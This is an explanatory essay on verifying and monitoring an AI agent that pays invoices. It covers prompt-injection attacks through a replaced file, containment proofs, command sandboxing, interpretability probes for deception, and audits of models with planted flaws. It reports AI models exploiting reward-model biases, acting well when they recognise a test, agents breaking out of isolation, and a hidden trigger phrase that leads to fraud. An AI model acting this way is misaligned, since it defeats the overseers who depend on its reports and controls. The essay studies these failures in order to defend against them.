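Their agent did about as well on the tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced its contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to declare data trustworthy, it blocked this attack but could no longer do some legitimate tasks. No rule about the source of data can distinguish a genuine request in the file from a false one.

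Strict labels can also stop an agent halfway through its work, because everything it does after reading something untrusted may count as untrusted too. *APPA* (2026) lets the agent inspect untrusted data in a separate, confined session so that its main work keeps its label. It reports that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.2% on the success rate of attacks like those in the test.

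### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney prove that the software carrying out an agent's actions obeys a policy whichever actions the model requests. They call this *containment verification*, and it doesn't require tracking data or predicting consequences. In the proof, the model is an unspecified procedure that can return any action on the action interface, in any order. The result therefore holds whether the model is aligned, malicious or choosing actions at random.

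Their theorem uses two descriptions of the software, a short abstract model and a detailed working version. Engineers first prove that the abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that the two versions start in matching states, that every step of the working version matches an abstract step with the same action, and that a working step is safe if its matching abstract step is safe. The theorem then guarantees that every step of the working version obeys the policy, no matter what chooses the actions.

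The invoice agent shows what such a policy looks like. Let its interface contain four actions: read a file, pay an account, send a report and stop. The software keeps the approved list L, the total D paid so far today and the set K of invoices already paid. The policy for payments is:

if the software pays amount m to account a for invoice k, then a ∈ L, 0 < m ≤ 2,000, D + m ≤ 50,000 and k ∉ K.

The software checks these conditions when the model requests a payment. If they all hold, it makes the payment, adds m to D and adds k to K. Otherwise it does nothing. The proof that the day's total never exceeds $50,000 uses an invariant, like the proof about looking up an account. D starts at 0, and no payment request can take it above 50,000, because a refused payment leaves it unchanged and an accepted one has passed the check. The other three actions don't affect D. The proof therefore covers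 every sequence of requests, including ones nobody has thought of.

Small details of the policy matter. Suppose the engineers had left out "0 < m". The model could request a payment of −$40,000, which would lower D by $40,000 even if the bank rejected it. The model could then send another $40,000. The proof that D stays below the limit would still be correct, but D would no longer equal the amount the company had paid.

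### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework that its developer describes as 100 lines long. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps in which each step's result determines the next step. The version they verified has an interface with four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take at most a fixed number of steps.

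Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. To prevent a model from simply describing what the code already did and calling it a safety property, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the property. Each specification then had to pass three checks:

- Dafny had to be able to read it within 30 seconds.
- The proof had to fail when software removed its main content, because a proof that succeeds without content shows nothing.
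- The proof had to fail when a language model put a plausible mistake into it.

Four runs covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions, with the code hidden and with it visible. Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

One specification passed every check even though one of its rules restricted nothing. In the document workflow, the main risk is that the agent reads a document it shouldn't. The specification's template had places for tools and approved tools but none for documents. When the model had no access to the code, it classified reading a document as using a tool, so the rule "every tool used is on the approved list" did restrict the documents. When it had access, it classified documents separately from tools and left the list of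 tools used empty. The rule was then true because the list had no entries, and nothing in the specification restricted the documents.

The same could happen to the invoice agent if the policy covered a list called "payments" while the software recorded its payments under "transfers". The "payments" list would stay empty, so a rule that every entry in it must be approved would hold no matter what the agent paid. Moon and Varshney suggest checking that each list in a policy can gain entries. A person could also ask for an example request that each rule would refuse, and be suspicious of any rule that has none.

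### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to a real system only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the interface. Moon and Varshney call this *effect exclusivity*, and they don't prove it. If the model's software can also open a network connection directly, the proof about payments remains correct, but the agent can bypass the payment program. Ordinary isolation therefore has to block every other route.

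The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions that link the two descriptions of the software, the Dafny verifier, the Dafny compiler that translates the verified program into Python, and a small piece of code that passes the model's output to that program. The proof doesn't cover timing, several processes running at once, or faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Separately from the proof, Moon and Varshney tested the finished program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

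They argue that a more capable model can't weaken their guarantee. This is true of the theorem, since it covers every possible choice of action. But the theorem assumes that nothing bypasses the interface, and this is less certain with a more capable model, which may find a flaw in the isolation underneath, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

Moon and Varshney also say that, to their knowledge, this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the model as an adversary and aims to prove containment at the point where software carries out the model's requests. Garby and colleagues say theirs is the first software that calls a language model and has machine-checked theorems about its own security. PocketFlow is much smaller than the frameworks most companies use, which Moon and Varshney leave for future work.

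### What happens when the interface includes a command line

Many useful agents can run any program through a command line. Suppose the company adds a fifth action to the invoice agent's interface, "run command c", where c is any text. The proof about the "pay" action still holds, but a command could start a program that contacts the bank, edits the approved list or emails the company's accounts to a stranger. The policy treats the command only as a string of characters, so proving that the software follows the policy doesn't rule out any of these actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general command line reduces their guarantee to whatever the command line itself guarantees.

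A list of forbidden commands doesn't solve the problem, because a programmer can write the same program in endlessly many ways. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make this prediction, but the calculation is generally intractable. The title overstates the result, which doesn't apply to an agent with only the four actions above. As with the earlier argument from Rice's theorem, the company can also refuse every command it hasn't proved safe.

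The system in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs a command in a disposable copy of the computer's files, records what the command does and holds back any network request, so it doesn't have to predict the command's effects. If the observed effects comply with the policy, the system makes the file changes permanent and sends the request; otherwise it discards both.

Tether also tracks labels, so it can allow a command and later block the same one. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a secret inventory into the report file, and the file's label changes to "sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. Tether still blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

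Tether can't detect which data a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing. Sistla and colleagues tested a single policy on two sets of coding tasks. Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace, and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that broke no data-flow rule and attacks that involved a database or another background service, which Tether can detect and block but not follow in detail.

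Only part of this system comes with a proof. Sistla and colleagues use Lean to prove properties of their policy language, for instance that no added rule can override a required one. They also let a company check that its own policy rules out a particular bad outcome. But they have not proved that the system correctly translates what the computer did into the policy's input. They tested this translation by running the same flow of data through many randomly chosen combinations of commands, and it is part of the trusted base.

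Tether's policies can describe copying a file or uploading it to an address, but not paying a particular account. If the invoice agent needed a command line, the company could use Tether to stop commands from reaching the bank and send every payment through its own verified program.

### Choosing a narrow interface that is still useful

A narrower interface gives a stronger guarantee but a less useful agent. CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its checks on. The invoice agent hands about 30 invoices a day to a clerk because its permissions don't let it handle them. The company may want to add a general action such as "send email", which takes an address and a text. A policy could require the address to be on a list, but it couldn't determine whether the text was acceptable, so the agent could reveal confidential prices to a supplier or talk a supplier's staff into something.

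A better approach is to find out what the clerk does and add an action for the most common job. Suppose 12 of the 30 invoices need a question to the supplier, and five standard questions cover them all. The company could add the action "ask about invoice k, question j", with j from 1 to 5. The software takes the supplier's address from the company's records and the wording from a fixed file. This adds one case to the proof and, at five minutes an invoice, saves the clerk an hour a day. The agent still can't write to anyone in its own words, and its choice of question conveys only about 2.3 bits of information per message.

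This method works for requests that people can reduce to a few fixed choices, but not for the daily report, which is meant to explain things nobody foresaw. The policy can limit the report's length and recipient, but the software will still deliver a report that meets both limits and says an unjustified 9% price rise is in line with the market.

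## Reading the network's internals as evidence

Suppose the agent wrongly reports that a supplier's 9% price rise is in line with the market. It may have compared the prices badly, or it may have recognised an overcharge and called it routine. The report could be worded identically in both cases, and neither the payment rules nor isolation can show which happened. Any difference would be in the computation that produced the report.

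The company can enforce a rule against knowingly false statements only if it can find out what the agent believes, and asking the agent is a weak way to do that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares asking an AI to asking someone whether they are a terrorist in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

Investigators who look inside the network start with a question, such as "Did the model recognise the overcharge?" They look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the answer is yes. The pattern may appear without affecting what the model writes, so they change it and see whether the model's report changes. Then they repeat both steps on invoices they didn't use to find the pattern.

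### Finding the pattern

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer updates. The simplest way to read them is with a *linear probe*. Investigators collect examples labelled yes or no and run the model on them. A program then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

high for the yes examples and low for the others, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the activations (3, 1) score 4, which means a 98% probability of yes. The activations (1, 2) score −1, or 27%.

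A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. The company could tell the model to hide overcharges in a thousand practice reports, but a model following that instruction may differ internally from one that hides an overcharge unprompted.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It addresses *superposition*, where a network stores more concepts than it has units. For example, a network with two units could store three concepts as three directions: "price rise" as (1, 0), "overcharge" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "refund" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is −0.5 for both an overcharge and a refund, so it has no clear meaning by itself. Someone who knows the three directions can still tell which concept is present, as long as few are active at once. If all three were equally active, they would cancel out.

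The autoencoder learns such directions from a large number of activations. It approximates each list of activations a by

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the d's are directions, called *features*, and the f's are their strengths, which are never negative and are mostly zero. In one common version, training minimises

|a − â|² + λ × (the number of features with a strength above zero).

The first term penalises errors in the approximation and the second penalises using many features at once. The formula doesn't require features to match human concepts, so researchers have to work out what each one means, usually by having a language model read the passages in which the feature is strongest and write an explanation. They test the explanation by having a model use it to predict how strong the feature will be in other passages.

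Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million found would be at most 3% of them.

*Circuit tracing* follows how features activate one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can test this by replacing the "Texas" feature with "California" and checking whether the answer changes to Sacramento. *J-Space* (2026), an article for general readers, mentions that Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in poems. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote,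 researchers had found only a small number, working by hand.

### Swapping soccer for rugby

An experiment at Anthropic shows the whole procedure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a particular set of internal directions determines what a model says it is thinking about. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it.

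To find the directions, they built a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each token the model can write, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. The lens does this with a table of numbers for each layer,

J = the average of ∂(final activations at position t′) / ∂(this layer's activations at position t),

taken over 1,000 texts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Each entry describes how much a small change in one activation changes one of the final activations, from which the model calculates its next token. A direction that leads to the word "soccer" in only one unusual passage mostly disappears from the average, while one that does so across many passages remains.

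The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer", but this was only a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues next measured how much of the activation lay along the soccer direction and how much along the rugby direction. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

They repeated the swap in 14 categories, such as countries and animals, always using a replacement that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the replacement rose into the top five.

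The researchers tested whether any direction that represents rugby would have worked equally well. They used another method to build a representation of each concept, taking the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about that concept. They then split each representation into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, yet swapping this part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers, the remainder had no effect.

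This is strong causal evidence for a narrow claim about what models from one developer report. It matters for the invoice agent because the lens can also show things that the model doesn't write. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Similarly, the lens might show "overcharge" while the agent writes about market prices. An investigator could then remove the direction for "overcharge" and see whether the report's wording changes.

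Interpretability can help detect an agent deceiving its manager about an overcharge. But if the agent never noticed the overcharge, there is no deception to find, and someone needs to check the prices to catch the mistake.

### Where simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would make probes more reliable, because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in its training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on the practical task of detecting requests with harmful intent from the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

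The probes' training set contained 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests looked harmful because they contained a dangerous request, but they asked only how many words it had. The final test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe on the raw activations reached more than 0.999 on the new examples. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new sources, where the researchers had expected them to beat it. Training the autoencoder further on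 conversations closed about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder's approximation loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the approximation â instead of the real activations a, the probe's score on the new examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before training the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result.

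Other teams often did not need sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probing methods on a wide range of datasets, and autoencoder probes rarely performed best. Simple methods also found faulty data about as well as autoencoders did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared when compared with a strong simple method. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also got better results from linear probes when detecting deceptive behaviour. Their own team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, but kept using them to explore unexplained behaviour.

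These results are good news for a company that wants a cheap alarm. Suppose a probe detects 90% of misleading reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the agent writes 365 reports in a year and two are misleading, the probe would raise about 1.8 correct alarms and 3.6 false ones, few enough for the manager to check them all. But the detection rate is harder to estimate for deception than for harmful intent, which researchers can label because it is a property of the text that the model reads. To estimate the 90% for the invoice agent, the company would need reports in which the agent was deceptive without being told to be, and it would have to know which ones those were.

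### Audits of models with a planted flaw

The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but a company that receives a new model doesn't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues made the test more realistic by planting a flaw in a model and not telling the investigators what it was.

Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" deliberately trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

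The exercise supports the claim that investigators can find a hidden problem nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because teams that used a mixture of methods might have succeeded without it. The teams also knew there was something to find. Investigators of an ordinary model don't know whether it has a flaw, so the company would want to know how often they report flaws in models that have none. A flaw planted on purpose may also be easier to find than one that appears by accident in a few unusual situations.

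Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on two models that had been given bad habits in training. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". An investigator can use words like these to decide where to look next, but two successes don't establish how often the method would find a flaw.

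### Internal evidence before a release

AI developers have begun to use these methods before releasing a model. The clearest case concerns models that behave well because they recognise a test. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

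The rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. But disturbing a network's activations can also make it behave worse for unrelated reasons, which would inflate the figure. Subtracting a random direction of the same size would help show how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. Even so, investigators who looked only at outputs would have recorded a perfect score.

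Anthropic published similar evidence for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, in the model's *system card*, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. According to allthings.how, the model mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it. It had also given a nearly final draft of the alignment section to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. That model's review noted that the assessment had been prepared under time pressure and left questions about evaluation awareness open.

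Internal evidence therefore changed what Anthropic knew and disclosed about Opus 4.7, but it did not stop the release. A buyer who reads such a system card should ask what result would have stopped the release. If the developer never set a threshold, it can consider the evidence and still release the model whatever the result.

An outside review of the next model, *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but says it states some conclusions more confidently than the methods justify. The reviewer argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness, and that reading the model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. Most of the AI evaluators also came from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

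### What a clean result leaves open

Even if investigators examine the invoice agent with all these tools and find no sign of deception, their explanation of the network will cover only part of its computation. In the comments on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle, but estimated that the best explanations so far account for something like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. Nanda added that an approximation can reproduce behaviour that nobody understands. Researchers can detect incomplete coverage by replacing part of the network with their explanation and measuring how much worse the model performs, much as the probe did worse on the autoencoder's approximation.

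The tools can also miss a feature that matters. The Jacobian lens finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so without an extension it might have no entry for "double billing". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A deeper problem is that a model can use information without representing it in a form that the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for a past-tense verb and asked for the next word. The model answered correctly, but "past" appeared in the lens only when they instead asked when the events took place.

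The AI system could come to describe price rises favourably as automatically as it chooses a tense. Its internal readings would then be the same for misleading reports as for honest ones. The company would learn this only if another source, such as an outside auditor, revealed that some of the reports were misleading.

Unlike the tests described earlier, a search that finds nothing also puts no upper limit on the chance that a problem exists. The result is the same whether the model is honest or the investigators looked in the wrong place. Investigators can plant flaws and count how many they find, but the success rate applies only to flaws similar to the planted ones. Finding 18 of 20 planted tendencies to hide overcharges doesn't show that they would find 90% of the tendencies that training produces by accident.

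A finding about one version of a model also may not hold for another. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that makes it an assistant. They found that reactions such as empathy and concern for safety appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message, but only after that training. A probe may also stop working after an update. If the old direction no longer carries the signal, the alarms stop, and the company may mistake this for an improvement in the agent. To catch the problem, the company has to run its labelled examples through each new version and check that the probe still separates them.

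Training can also change what the tools show. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards it behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When they removed the directions for those words, most of the improvement disappeared, so in this case the words were connected to the behaviour. But Goodhart's law applies to a network's internals too, so a developer who trained a model until the word "trick" no longer appeared would have much weaker evidence of good behaviour. The model might have stopped tricking people, or it might only have stopped representing tricks in a readable form.

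### How far to rely on it

Amodei argues that interpretability could become something like an MRI scan for AI, a check that would be highly likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power. He considers tests of outputs unreliable for this purpose because a deceptive model would produce reassuring outputs. In 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first, possibly in 2026 or 2027.

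Nanda used to hold a similar view. His essay accepts that tests of outputs have deep flaws, but argues that people who conclude that safety must rest on interpretability don't judge it as strictly as they judge those tests. Interpretability researchers have no record of a model's true concepts to check their findings against. Besides its clear structures, a network may also contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. And a sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and he expects neither interpretability nor tests of outputs to reach it for systems far more intelligent than people. He is unsure of this forecast, since large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't.

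Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model does, and an alarm can trigger a more intensive check. Investigators can also use internal evidence to find possible explanations for strange behaviour and then confirm them in other ways. He is more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't.

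A reader of his essay argued, in Amodei's favour, that a commercial model's internals may be a better guide than its outputs, because developers put great effort into making the outputs sound friendly. This could be true even if internals and outputs seem equally informative in laboratory experiments. The advantage would shrink if developers began to train on the internals too.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda edited his essay to acknowledge that Amodei had not quite called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception. Even if Anthropic meets its goal, a method that detects *most* problems would not let the invoice company claim that its agent never misleads the manager. The unresolved finding about Opus 4.7 suggests that Anthropic was still some way from that goal in April 2026.

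Nanda's view has since moved further from the original ambition. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his message as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would now measure its progress on practical tasks with clear results, such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. The team felt that it had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders on technical metrics without learning whether they were useful.

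Some researchers think this gives up too much. A commenter on the announcement argued that the most important scientific discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability now has to compete with simpler methods on their terms, so work survives only if it raises a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. The results on harmful intent are a good argument for keeping the comparison with simpler methods, since researchers would otherwise have gone on overrating autoencoders. But the objection is persuasive for cases like the past tense, because a team judged only on how well it detects known kinds of deception has little reason to find out why a habit can guide a model's writing without showing up in the lens.

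## Turning an interpretation into a proof

An investigator who understands part of a network can describe what it probably does, but can't put a limit on how often it fails. Researchers have tried three ways to get such a number: using their understanding to shorten a proof about the network, extracting the learned algorithm as ordinary code and verifying the code, and accepting a reasoned estimate where a proof isn't feasible.

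### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer and 8,320 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of a single input.

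The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. A network divides its attention among the numbers in the list, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one lower would. The network then copies what it attends to. In the list 12, 50, 7, 31, nearly all the attention goes to 50. If 49 replaced the 12, then 49 would get about 23% of the attention and 50 would get about 77%.

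Because the network averages what it copies, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore checks only simpler lists, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the network answers from that position. If the network is right on all the simpler lists made from an input, it is right on that input. This proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and shows that the network is at least 95.3% accurate.

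Still shorter proofs assume the worst about whole groups of numbers instead of checking each one.

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assumes the worst about all numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same, but ignores how some quantities are related | 2 million | 34.9% |
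| Assumes the worst, and replaces two parts of the network with simple patterns | 2 million | 61.0% |

Ignoring a relation between two quantities loosens the bound, as in interval arithmetic, because the proof takes the minimum of each quantity separately, even if both minimums can't occur at once. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the lost tightness by moving most of what the two quantities share into one of them before taking the minimums.

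The researchers' theorems hold for every network of this design, so if they have misunderstood the network, the calculation will return a low bound but not a false one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods. In the original experiments, among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better.

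The bound is still an average over inputs. An accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on up to 790,000 lists, and a fraudster would look for those lists.

### Why small errors weaken the bound

No explanation of a network is exact. Gross and colleagues found that the rule "pay more attention to larger numbers" describes almost everything about how these networks distribute attention. The networks calculate attention by multiplying several tables of numbers together. But when the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

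Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each of size 0.01, and the network's answer changes if they add up to more than 0.5. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, their sum is typically about 0.1 and the answer doesn't change. If they all have the same sign, the sum is 1. A proof has to allow for a sum of 1 unless it can show that some of the errors cancel. More layers make the problem worse. If each layer could double the error it receives, 30 layers could multiply it by about a billion, and a proof has to allow for that unless it can rule it out, even if errors never grow that much in practice.

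Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability won't solve the problem, because no one could find and write down the missing step in the proof. Later work has handled a larger network, but only for narrower claims, such as those in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* about attention within single layers of GPT-2.

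### Replacing the network with code

A company could avoid proving anything about a network if it could extract what the network learned and run that instead. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on this step. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the extraction in *Opening the AI black box* (2024) for small *recurrent* networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory.

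Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it looks at the values the memory takes. If a memory number is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is storing the whole numbers k = 1, 2, 4 and 5 as 1.5k + 0.2. MIPS replaces the memory with those whole numbers, or with bits, and lists how each step changes them. Finally, it searches for a short formula that fits the list, then writes a Python program.

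In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, the output digit and the carry. The extracted program adds the two current digits and the carry, writes 1 if the sum is odd, and carries 1 if the sum is more than 1. Children learn to add the same way, but with ten digits instead of two. Michaud and colleagues then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny, the verification language from the PocketFlow study, that the program adds *any* two binary numbers correctly.

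MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already removed every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the failures come from the extraction. One cause was noise, which made a few entries in the list wrong even though the memory values were almost whole numbers, so no formula fitted. The other was that some networks don't count in separate steps. The network that found the most frequent number so far stored a continuously varying quantity, so MIPS had no whole numbers to find. MIPS also failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far.

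A proof about the extracted program is as strong as any other software proof. The company now uses the program instead of the network, so the two don't have to match exactly. But the proof needs a specification, and anyone who can specify addition can also write a program for it. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples, solved 30 of the same tasks in early 2024, and agents have since become much better at writing code and proving it correct. Extraction would be most useful for skills that nobody can program directly, such as recognising that a price rise is unjustified, but those skills are also the least likely to reduce to a few whole numbers and a short formula.

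### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that one way to avoid the build-up of errors is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, had already proposed a theory for this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes *heuristic arguments*, which produce a best guess that later arguments can revise.

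Suppose two complicated calculations each produce a bit, A and B, and nobody can find a reason why either should favour 0 or 1. The estimate that A is 1 is then 1/2, and so is the estimate for B. With no known connection between them, a heuristic argument presumes independence and estimates the chance that both are 1 as

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Suppose someone then notices that the calculations share a step, and that when A is 1, B is also 1 in 80% of cases. The estimate rises to 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If they instead found that B is always the opposite of A, the estimate would fall to 0.

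Relying on proofs alone would give a worse guess here. If we can prove only that the product AB lies between 0 and 1, we would guess the midpoint, 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for each of the other three combinations of A and B, so the four probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

The presumption of independence can also be badly wrong. Large numbers are prime with a known frequency, so if neighbouring numbers were independent, infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 would both be prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Christiano and colleagues also accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. If two connections between A and B cancel out, the estimate of 1/4 is correct, and accounting for only one of them makes it less accurate. In 2022 they listed six properties that a good general method should have and knew of no method with all six.

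If we presume the 100 small errors are independent, their total is about 0.1 instead of 1. That estimate is probably right, but it isn't a sound bound, and it doesn't have a confidence level like a statistical bound.

### Estimating very rare outputs

ARC wants to use such estimates for failures too rare to find by testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text from eight precisely defined distributions and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They first measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, then picked tokens whose rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

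*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for how much more likely the search made them. Suppose the search produces a distribution in which 1% of inputs trigger the output, and each of those inputs is 10,000 times as likely as it was originally. The estimated probability of the output under the original distribution is then 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million.

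*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need to find an input that triggers the rare token. In its main version, the researchers run the model on ordinary inputs and split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts. They assume the parts are also independent, so they can pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other. From 65,536 runs they get about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and they count how many would produce the token.

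Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails whenever the search finds nothing. If an agent pays a fraudster only when an invoice contains a secret phrase, a search that never finds the phrase will make the agent look safe.

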